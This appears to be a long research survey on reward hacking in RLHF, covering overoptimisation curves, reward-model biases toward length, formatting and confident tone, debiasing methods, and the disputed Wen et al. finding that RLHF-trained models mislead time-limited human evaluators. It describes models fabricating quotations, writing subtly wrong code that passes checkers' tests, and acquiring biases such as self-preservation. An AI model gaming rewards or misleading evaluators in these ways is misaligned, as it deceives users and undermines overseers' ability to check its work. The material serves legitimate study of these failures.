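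They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average value of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

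Here α describes the early gains and β how fast they erode. (This β is unrelated to the penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β 0.25, the gain would peak at 1, at about n = 150, and choosing from 22,000 answers instead would reduce the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

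With larger reward models and more comparisons, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimisation, but they did not exploit the reward model more, as the researchers had expected them to. A penalty on KL divergence affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

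Random error in the reward model would not have produced the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it partly selects for noise. When quality and noise vary equally, only half of any increase in the score is real, but true quality still keeps rising. Since the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have been of another kind. The rare trick in the earlier example is one possibility, because its error is large and tied to a particular type of answer.

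*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even someone who knew the exact quality of each could only pick the best, and the best of a large random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only 40%. In their experiments, this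 formula fitted much better than one in which gains grow in proportion to the data or its square root, although log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. Optimising beyond what the data support adds nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

These experiments concern the gap between the human rating and the training reward. They provide little evidence about the gap between the human rating and true quality, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If the gold model missed late errors, the measure of success would miss them too. Collecting more comparisons brings a reward model closer to its raters, which helps when the problem is in the reward model. If the raters miss late errors, more comparisons train the reward model to reproduce that mistake more closely.

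### Flaws that come with good work

A flaw can also earn reward without fooling anyone if it usually appears in the better of two answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that the model in training usually writes the answers that raters compare. If its best answers also tend to promote a certain brand, raters who choose them for their quality will appear to favour the brand too, because the comparisons don't record their reasons.

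To test this, the researchers trained a model to link quality with a harmless quirk. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model was supposed to write either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't, with equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the top and bottom answers formed a comparison. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people ranked answers in the same way, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

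The reward model trained on these comparisons came to favour the quirk itself. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time. GPT-4.1, which supplied its training labels, had preferred the answer that didn't mention AI in 79% of such pairs. That mild preference had little effect on GPT-4.1's rankings in the training data, because the answers there differed much more in quality.

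Optimisation then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from about 20% to 60% with best-of-16 sampling, and to 100% with either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation. Hahm and colleagues also found that best-of-n sampling increased nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and an inclination towards self-preservation. The keyword's frequency rose from 11% to 33% even when answers containing it were only slightly better, but it didn't rise when they were no better.

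A rater in this experiment could notice every mention of AI and still sensibly choose the better answer, so the effect did not require inattention. Inattention makes the problem worse when the flaw is serious. Raters who see a dangerous instruction in an otherwise excellent answer can reject it, which weakens the correlation between the flaw and being chosen. If they don't read the part containing the instruction, the correlation remains, and the flaw is rewarded along with the rest of the answer.

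The effect doesn't require the model to know that it is in training, although "tampering" sounds deliberate. The researchers created the link between flaw and quality themselves, so the experiment doesn't show where such a link would come from, and they call it an open question whether such links arise in standard training. They did show that the comparisons alone can pass a bias on. When two models without the link were trained with rewards based on the biased comparisons, one went from mentioning AI in 10% of answers to 21%, and the other from 11% to 15%. In another test, the bias grew under best-of-n sampling when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

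An unbiased reward model doesn't solve the problem if the policy still links the flaw to quality. Four outside reward models scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar, yet best-of-n sampling with any of them made the keyword more common, because the good answers contained it. Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did not fix the problem either. With reinforcement learning, two of them limited the keyword to 59% to 67% of answers, but the resulting policies beat the original model in only 64% to 70% of comparisons. With the third, every answer contained the keyword, and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons.

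Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy suppressed the keyword better, but only after several rounds. By then nearly all of the policy's answers mentioned AI, so the keyword appeared in both answers in most new comparisons and no longer helped to predict the winner. In the fifth round the keyword's growth slowed sharply, but so did the improvement in quality.

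## Length, formatting and confident tone

A policy can make an answer longer, put key terms in bold or state its claims more firmly without making the claims more accurate. Few experiments trace the effect of one of these surface cues from the raters' choices to the trained policy.

### Length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes outputs longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of RLHF's apparent improvement was just length. They trained small Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Average output length grew from 100 tokens to 230 on general questions with human comparisons of answers (the WebGPT dataset), from 203 to 257 on technical questions where upvotes stood in for ratings, and from 59 to 94 on chats with artificially generated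 preferences.

They then sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If the trained policy scores no better than the old one at the same length, its whole gain comes from longer outputs. For general questions, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so length accounted for about 98% of the gain. That figure is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. But with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the outputs shorter, length still accounted for 85%. In the original runs, length accounted for 73% of the gain for chat and 47% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

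Raters in the WebGPT data preferred longer answers only slightly, choosing them in 55.7% of comparisons. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way reward models learn. Throughout training, the model's predictions stayed uncertain for most comparisons, and the ones it predicted with confidence were mostly those in which the longer answer had won. When a confident prediction was wrong, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher. A weak but simple pattern such as length can dominate the reward if the real reasons for people's choices are hard to learn.

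In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On general questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On chat, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were AI models prompted to imitate human raters, and they may favour length themselves. But that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight chat replies from the starting model gave even longer outputs (117 tokens, compared with 98 for length-only training) and won just 52% of the time. Some of the extra length from training probably carried content. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length by being more descriptive.

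Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) later tested length on people directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. For each question, GPT-4o produced a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, under instructions to change only the length. Three people judged each pair. Leaving out ties, the majority chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, whereas four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average. Padding therefore worked on the reward models but mostly failed on people, much as Stiennon and colleagues had found with their edited summaries.

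These raters were unusually careful, however. They had to justify each choice in writing, could judge no more than three pairs, and knew the researchers would reject careless work. A rater paid a flat fee to judge a hundred pairs might be easier to impress.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in nearly 50,000 pairs of responses on which Chatbot Arena users had voted. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the others, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gap for bold type was much larger in GPT-4's choices, at 43% of the responses it preferred and 17% of those it rejected. The researchers conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour lists, bold type and exclamation marks, but that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links.

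Counts like these can't separate the effect of formatting from that of content, since better chatbots may also use more lists. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 200 responses with each kind of formatting and made a copy of each without it. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with lists 76%. Reward models varied a lot. One scored the version with bold type higher in 95.5% of pairs but the version with emojis higher in only 15%, so training a policy on its scores would have rewarded bold type and penalized emojis.

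No people judged those pairs, but Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar test with human raters. Reward models scored the more structured version of an answer higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. A policy that learns from these reward models to write lists is therefore giving readers something they like.

Formatting becomes a problem when it outweighs content. Zhang and colleagues describe two responses that both correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 judged the second slightly better because its notation was more rigorous. When the researchers put parts of the first response in bold without changing its wording, GPT-4 ranked it above the second.

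They also measured how little biased data it takes to produce such a preference in a reward model. They started from a public dataset of comparisons, UltraFeedback, and removed every example that contained bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one won. After training, they tested how often the reward model scored the formatted version of a new response higher:

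| Biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted examples, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs were probably so effective because no counterexamples remained and only formatting could explain which answer won. Ordinary data would contain some plain answers that beat formatted ones, so a few hundred careless choices would presumably matter less there.

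Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. A Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold type and lists used more of both after direct preference optimisation. This happened even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data, which had no planted bias. That result is the closest of these to ordinary training, though the model was small, with 8 billion parameters.

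The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, as it does in PPO. In iterative direct preference optimisation, the first round, on 20,000 prompts, made the policy about as biased as one-off training on 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that formatting is usually easier to change than the quality of the content.

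### Confident tone

Confidence is more worrying than formatting because it can affect whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined which errors lower overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers scored outputs from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misreadings of the prompt, which take effort to check, lowered it much less.

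The researchers then varied the tone. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", or in a cautious and uncertain way. A second pair of instructions asked for complex, technical language or for short, simple words. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs without seeing the hidden instructions, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups marked these shares of outputs as containing a factual error:

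| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When there was no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers marked errors in about a fifth as many outputs as the researchers did. When the tone was assertive, they marked errors in only about a tenth as many. Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive group, where the researchers found the most. Misreadings of the prompt followed the same pattern. With an assertive tone, crowdworkers marked them in 2.6% of outputs and the researchers in 19.3%.

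The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 per pair, and their median earnings came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. That leaves little time to look anything up. Nearly all of them still paid some attention, since they gave a lower rating to a planted answer to the wrong question more than 97% of the time.

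The exact figures call for caution because only about sixty outputs per style were checked, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The true error rates also differed between styles, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may also have been wrong. They marked more factual errors in the planted answers too, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and then judge its details to match. If so, some of the marks on cautious answers may reflect a poor first impression. A confident policy would still benefit, because it would avoid both these marks and marks for real errors.

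Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex answers (4.4%) as in simple ones (5.1%), but the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

The evidence that training makes models more assertive is weaker. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may just sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also compared two models. Meta had trained Llama 2 13B with RLHF on the model's own outputs, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command 52B on preference scores without that step. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same quality rating. The models also differ in size, maker and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, and the researchers call it preliminary. Llama 2 didn't always sound confident either. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that doing so at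 home might be illegal and gave no recipe. When told to be assertive, it took on the tone of an enthusiastic expert. RLHF may have made it better at adopting whatever tone the prompt asks for.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models respond to jargon and vagueness. Both habits are related to confidence, which Hosking and colleagues didn't test on reward models. When GPT-4o added jargon to an answer, people chose that version 20.9% of the time, while reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. The reward models also favoured vague answers, which touch on many points without saying much about any, in about 61% of cases. Because the questions were technical, three of the researchers judged these pairs themselves, and their majority verdict went against the reward models more than half the time. A vague answer makes few claims specific enough to be wrong, so a rater looking for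 errors will find few.

### Do readers simply want longer, better organised answers?

Much of this could just be good writing. A list is easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer often says more. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate, and Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive.

The reply is convincing for lists, since careful readers chose the structured version even when the content was the same. For length, it depends on whether the extra words add information. The readers who rejected padding were comparing answers meant to contain the same information, so their choices don't show whether they would have welcomed a longer answer that told them more.

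Pairs of answers with the same content and different form are the best way to isolate a cue, but they are hard to make. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also fix a typo or smooth out the wording, and readers may respond to that instead. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the original answer and then shorten the result. They compared the two rewrites, since any general polish should affect both. Removing the asterisks around a bold word isolates the cue even better, but direct edits like this only work for simple formatting.

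Even comparing two answers that differ only in form shows only that form affects the rater's choice, not whether it helps the reader. That takes a second measurement, such as whether readers understand the answer better or catch more of its mistakes. In the experiment on tone, crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, even though there were at least as many to find, so the assertive wording can't have been helping them judge the facts. None of these studies included a similar test for lists, such as putting the same false claim in a list and in a paragraph and comparing how often readers catch it.

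An experimenter could test the loan example from the beginning this way, by writing both the correct and the incorrect answer in plain and formatted versions. If formatting only makes answers easier to read, raters should reject the wrong figure at least as often in bold as in plain text, because it is easier to find. If they accept it more often in bold, the formatting is leading them to approve an error.

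### Removing the effect of length from a score

The corrections face the same difficulty, since a developer who removes the reward for a cue may also remove the reward for whatever good things come with it. The clearest case is AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. The score is the chatbot's win rate, and developers could raise it by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

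P(model wins) = σ(m + φ · tanh(d/s) + g)

Here m is the difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and g adjusts for how hard the prompt is for each model. The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. The weight φ measures how much length affects the judge's choices for this model. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted formula gives a win rate adjusted for length.

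Suppose a model has m = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. On a prompt with g = 0, its chance of beating the baseline is 55%. Without the length term, that chance drops to 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Model and score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
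|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt. Before the correction, asking the same model for more detail was enough to win 64% of comparisons with this baseline. The correction almost eliminated this advantage. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF.

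The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had been giving length more weight than Arena users do. It doesn't show that the users themselves judge well, and Dubois and colleagues note that they may focus on surface features. (The organisation behind Chatbot Arena has since published its own analysis of style.)

A developer could also game the correction by cutting short the answers a model was going to get wrong anyway, because the formula would then attribute the model's losses to brevity. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on φ, the length coefficient, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first and to length second.

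More fundamentally, the formula doesn't account for why longer answers win. Suppose a user asks about a drug's side effects, and one model lists all eight while the other lists four. The fuller answer is longer and should win. If this happens often, φ will be large, and the correction will remove part of the credit for completeness along with any credit for padding. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score still fell from 50% to 41.9% when it had to be concise, which could mean that some length bias remains or that the short answers left out something useful.

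### Reward models that ignore form

Correcting scores afterwards is enough for a leaderboard, but training a policy requires a better reward. Singhal and colleagues tried penalising length, leaving long outputs out of training and strengthening the KL penalty. These fixes usually reduced the growth in length but never stopped it, and some runs failed to learn at all.

They also balanced the data so that, for any given difference in length, the shorter answer won as often as the longer one. For general questions, this removed the reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Part of the loss may come from having less data. The rest is hard to interpret because raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time in this dataset, so a reward model that stops preferring longer answers will lose accuracy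 whether or not the raters had good reasons for choosing them. For technical questions, accuracy also fell, from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with this less accurate reward model wrote much shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257) and beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time.

A more targeted approach splits the reward model in two. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for length and one for quality. Both learn from the same human comparisons, and developers discard the length head before they train the policy. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to bold type and lists. If q is the quality score and f is the form score, training minimises a loss of roughly this kind:

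−log σ[(q + f)(chosen) − (q + f)(rejected)] + λ[|corr(q, form)| − corr(f, form)]

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the two scores together to predict people's choices. The second part, weighted by λ, pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with "form", a count such as the number of bold words, and the form score towards a high correlation with it.

Before the correction, when two responses had the same content, the reward model scored the one with bold type higher in 89% of pairs and the one with lists higher in 92.5%. Afterwards the figures were 50.5% and 53%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy on reasoning rose from 85.1% to 89.7%, and the other categories changed by less than two points. Deleting every comparison that contained bold type or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in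 all four categories.

The method worked less well at first on bold type, which is so rare in the data that many batches of examples contain almost none. The correlation therefore varies widely from batch to batch, and training on it damaged the quality score. Accuracy on reasoning fell as low as 77.6% until the researchers grouped the examples by whether they contained bold type and skipped the correlation term for batches without any.

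The good RewardBench results don't show what happens when formatting makes a response better. Zhang and colleagues removed test pairs in which only one response had the formatting, to measure skills that don't depend on it. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded cases where a numbered list is the better answer. Removing a quality score's correlation with length could also make it miss real differences in quality. If quality consisted equally of accuracy and completeness, the two were unrelated, and more complete answers were always longer, a score uncorrelated with length would have to ignore completeness entirely.

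### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues took a third approach and trained the reward model on examples in which the answer with the cue is rejected. They found comparisons in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original verdict. For example, a rejected answer might be rewritten to be full of jargon, while the preferred answer stays plainly written. For each cue, 500 to 1,000 such pairs were enough to change the reward models noticeably, and their RewardBench scores barely fell.

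Across the five cues studied, the average gap between how often reward models and people favoured the cue fell from 20.5 points to 10. The share of individual pairs on which reward models and people disagreed fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The reward models had learned to favour the cues less often, but they had learned much less about when people like them.

The reward models now scored the longer answer higher about 15 points less often, which brought their overall rate much closer to people's. But their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11, so it may not have improved. People disliked jargon and vagueness more consistently, and disagreement on those clearly fell, by 17 and 23 points respectively.

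The training may have done harm on structure. Reward models and people had already agreed on most of these pairs, and disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although this change is also within the margin of error. The researchers call this overcorrection, which is likely because the cue always appears in the losing answer of the training pairs. That teaches a reward model to treat lists as a fault instead of judging the content. Adding the cue to the winning answer in some pairs would make the training more neutral.

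All of these methods require developers to know which cue to correct, and fixing some cues can leave others uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting biases. It still scored the bolded version higher in 77.5% of same-content pairs, and its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. Developers can easily count bold words and list items, but they have no such feature to measure when a false claim sits in the part of an answer that raters skip.

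## Whether trained models mislead time-limited checkers

Testing whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch requires tasks with known answers, people who check outputs under a time limit, and the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment with 150 hours of human checking and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Other researchers have since argued that flaws in the training set-up explain much of the result.

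### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers kept only the correct choice and the most popular wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time. The model was a version of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned to imitate answers and arguments from earlier research on debate. It had to pick a choice and write an argument for it. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

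The researchers then trained both models with PPO. For question answering, they did this twice, each time with a different reward model. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons based on Chatbot Arena votes. The task-specific one learned from verdicts that people in an earlier study had given, without a time limit, on 8,525 answers to QuALITY questions. No comparable set of verdicts existed for programs, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

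Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to evaluate answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. To evaluate programs, they hired 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python well. They had started with 45 and 20 people respectively, and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who accepted any argument the model produced. Those evaluating answers had three minutes and could consult the whole passage, while those evaluating programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and none judged the same question twice.

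Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a right verdict on an answer, $1.50 for a wrong one, and between $1 and $9 for a verdict on a program. They had more reason to be right than raters paid a flat fee, and probably more time than many of them.

### More approval without more correct answers

After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs, made more mistakes and accepted a larger share of the wrong outputs, which is the false positive rate:

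| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, question answering | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Task-specific, question answering | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two easiest tests, programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed with the general reward, falling by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a case study. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

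The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates refer to the same questions. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions per set-up. If each question received one independent verdict, chance could plausibly account for a difference of about 13 points, which is smaller than all three increases.

Evaluators became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than more generous towards all outputs. Approvals are the right and wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, while errors are the wrong outputs they accepted and the right ones they rejected. Subtracting the change in errors from the change in approvals therefore shows what happened to the right outputs. If about half the answers were right throughout, approval of right answers rose by only about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about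 10 with the task-specific one. In programming, it hardly changed.

Evaluators were also more confident in some of their mistakes. In question answering, they gave 100% confidence to more wrong answers. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. The pay scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so their confidence ratings are not reliable as probabilities.

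Most evaluators made more errors, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result. In question answering, error rates rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward and 71% with the task-specific reward, and in programming they rose for 90%. The average increase was statistically clear in question answering (p = 0.003 for both rewards) but only just significant in programming (p = 0.049).

Evaluators caught fewer errors after RLHF, though they tried at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on answers in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

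Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain why evaluators accepted more errors. In question answering, though, this reward ignored the argument for the chosen answer. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Correct answers with weak arguments mislead fewer people but don't help them much.

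### How wrong outputs became convincing

Before RLHF, the model already invented evidence, but often so badly that evaluators noticed. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals, it defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' income. After RLHF, it defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of dollar figures and percentages. An evaluator wrote that the statement and statistics showed the answer was correct.

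The trained model also picked out real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it contradicted itself less. The starting model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended up defending the other, so evaluators could tell something was wrong. After training, the remaining mistakes were more often subtle confusions about cause and effect. These are changes in the arguments themselves, rather than in surface cues such as bold type or length. An evaluator could read every word of such an argument and still miss the error without going back to the passage, and at 200 words a minute, three minutes is enough to read about a sixth of it.

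When checking programs, evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as code that looked up an item before the start of a list. The trained model made fewer of these obvious mistakes. Its wrong programs also used fewer helper functions and had more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied more on running tests. In several examples, a wrong program from the trained model passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas a wrong program from the starting model typically failed the first one.

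In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. Evaluators could spot the error in the starting model's program because it was in a short, clearly named function, but they approved the trained model's program after it passed all their tests.

The researchers also tried using a small classifier, called a probe, to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method works almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a hidden trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs. A safeguard that works on deliberately planted behaviour may therefore fail on errors that training unintentionally makes convincing.

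### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this experiment in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025). When they ran the original code for question answering with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

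The critics traced this to the training inputs. The code cut the text given to the policy to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened version didn't contain enough information to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score about 56 or 57%. Choosing the more plausible-sounding answer might raise that a little, but accuracy had little room to improve, so it is much less surprising that correctness barely changed.

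The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the model's answer with its argument, not the story. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the policy could learn little except how to sound right. They classify the experiment as one whose set-up produced the misleading behaviour, the kind of research Wen and colleagues had contrasted with their own.

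Their claim that the original paper never mentions these limits is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the inputs to the reward models, and the story is not among them. But the main text doesn't explain this and describes the training as standard practice, so few readers would have realised that the story was missing.

Chandna and colleagues then reran question answering with the general reward, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a model that could handle longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering rather than after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

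The rerun has serious limits. It covers only one of the three set-ups, and it changed the model, the prompts and the available text at the same time. The new prompts also described a system that checks quotations against the story, and instructed the reward model not to trust any that failed the check. That would discourage fabricated quotations, one of the original model's main tactics. Nobody repeated the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues explain that each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics cards, a lot for their academic budget.

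They tried to separate the effects of the changes by restoring the missing text problem while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking, since it didn't cause hacking in the newer set-up. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, even though the policy is still getting more reward without being right more often.

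### The reply

Wen and colleagues responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that the reward model lacked the story by design, to stand in for a person with too little time to check every answer against a long text. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

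They also defended the word "unintended", on the grounds that they had not told the model to deceive anyone, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or directly rewarded deception. The reward was flawed, but the model misled people who were not part of its training. They now described the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a problem in order to study it, and said that intention is a matter of degree.

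A commenter on the post objected that the original paper had not presented itself that way, and the paper does describe its methods as "standard, innocuous practices". But this wording matters less than whether a reward model without access to the story behaves like a human rater with limited time.

### What a blind reward shows about hurried raters

A rater who checks a little creates a different incentive from one who checks nothing. Suppose a rater checks an answer properly with probability q and then always gives the right verdict. Otherwise, the rater approves with a probability s, which depends on how convincing the argument is. If a share a of the policy's answers is right, its average approval is:

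qa + (1 − q)s

When the rater checks no answers (q = 0), a model can raise its approval only by being more convincing. If the rater checks one answer in five, raising accuracy from 50% to 72% increases approval by 4.4 points, while raising s, the approval rate for unchecked answers, from 50% to 70% increases it by 16. These numbers are invented, but they show why both sides have a point. Even occasional checks reward accuracy, though being more convincing can still raise approval more.

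The evaluators' results suggest that q was above zero. Before RLHF, they gave the right verdict on 57 to 59% of answers in three minutes. That is only a little above chance, but it would have given a reward model trained on such verdicts, with the story available, some signal in favour of right answers. A reward model without the story therefore understates how much hurried raters check.

How realistic the blind reward is also depends on whether the evidence is in the prompt. If a user pastes in a report and asks a question about it, an ordinary reward model would receive the report as part of the prompt. If an answer cites a study that isn't in the prompt, the reward model usually doesn't have the study, and a busy rater may not open it. The experiment models the second situation better, although QuALITY questions look like the first.

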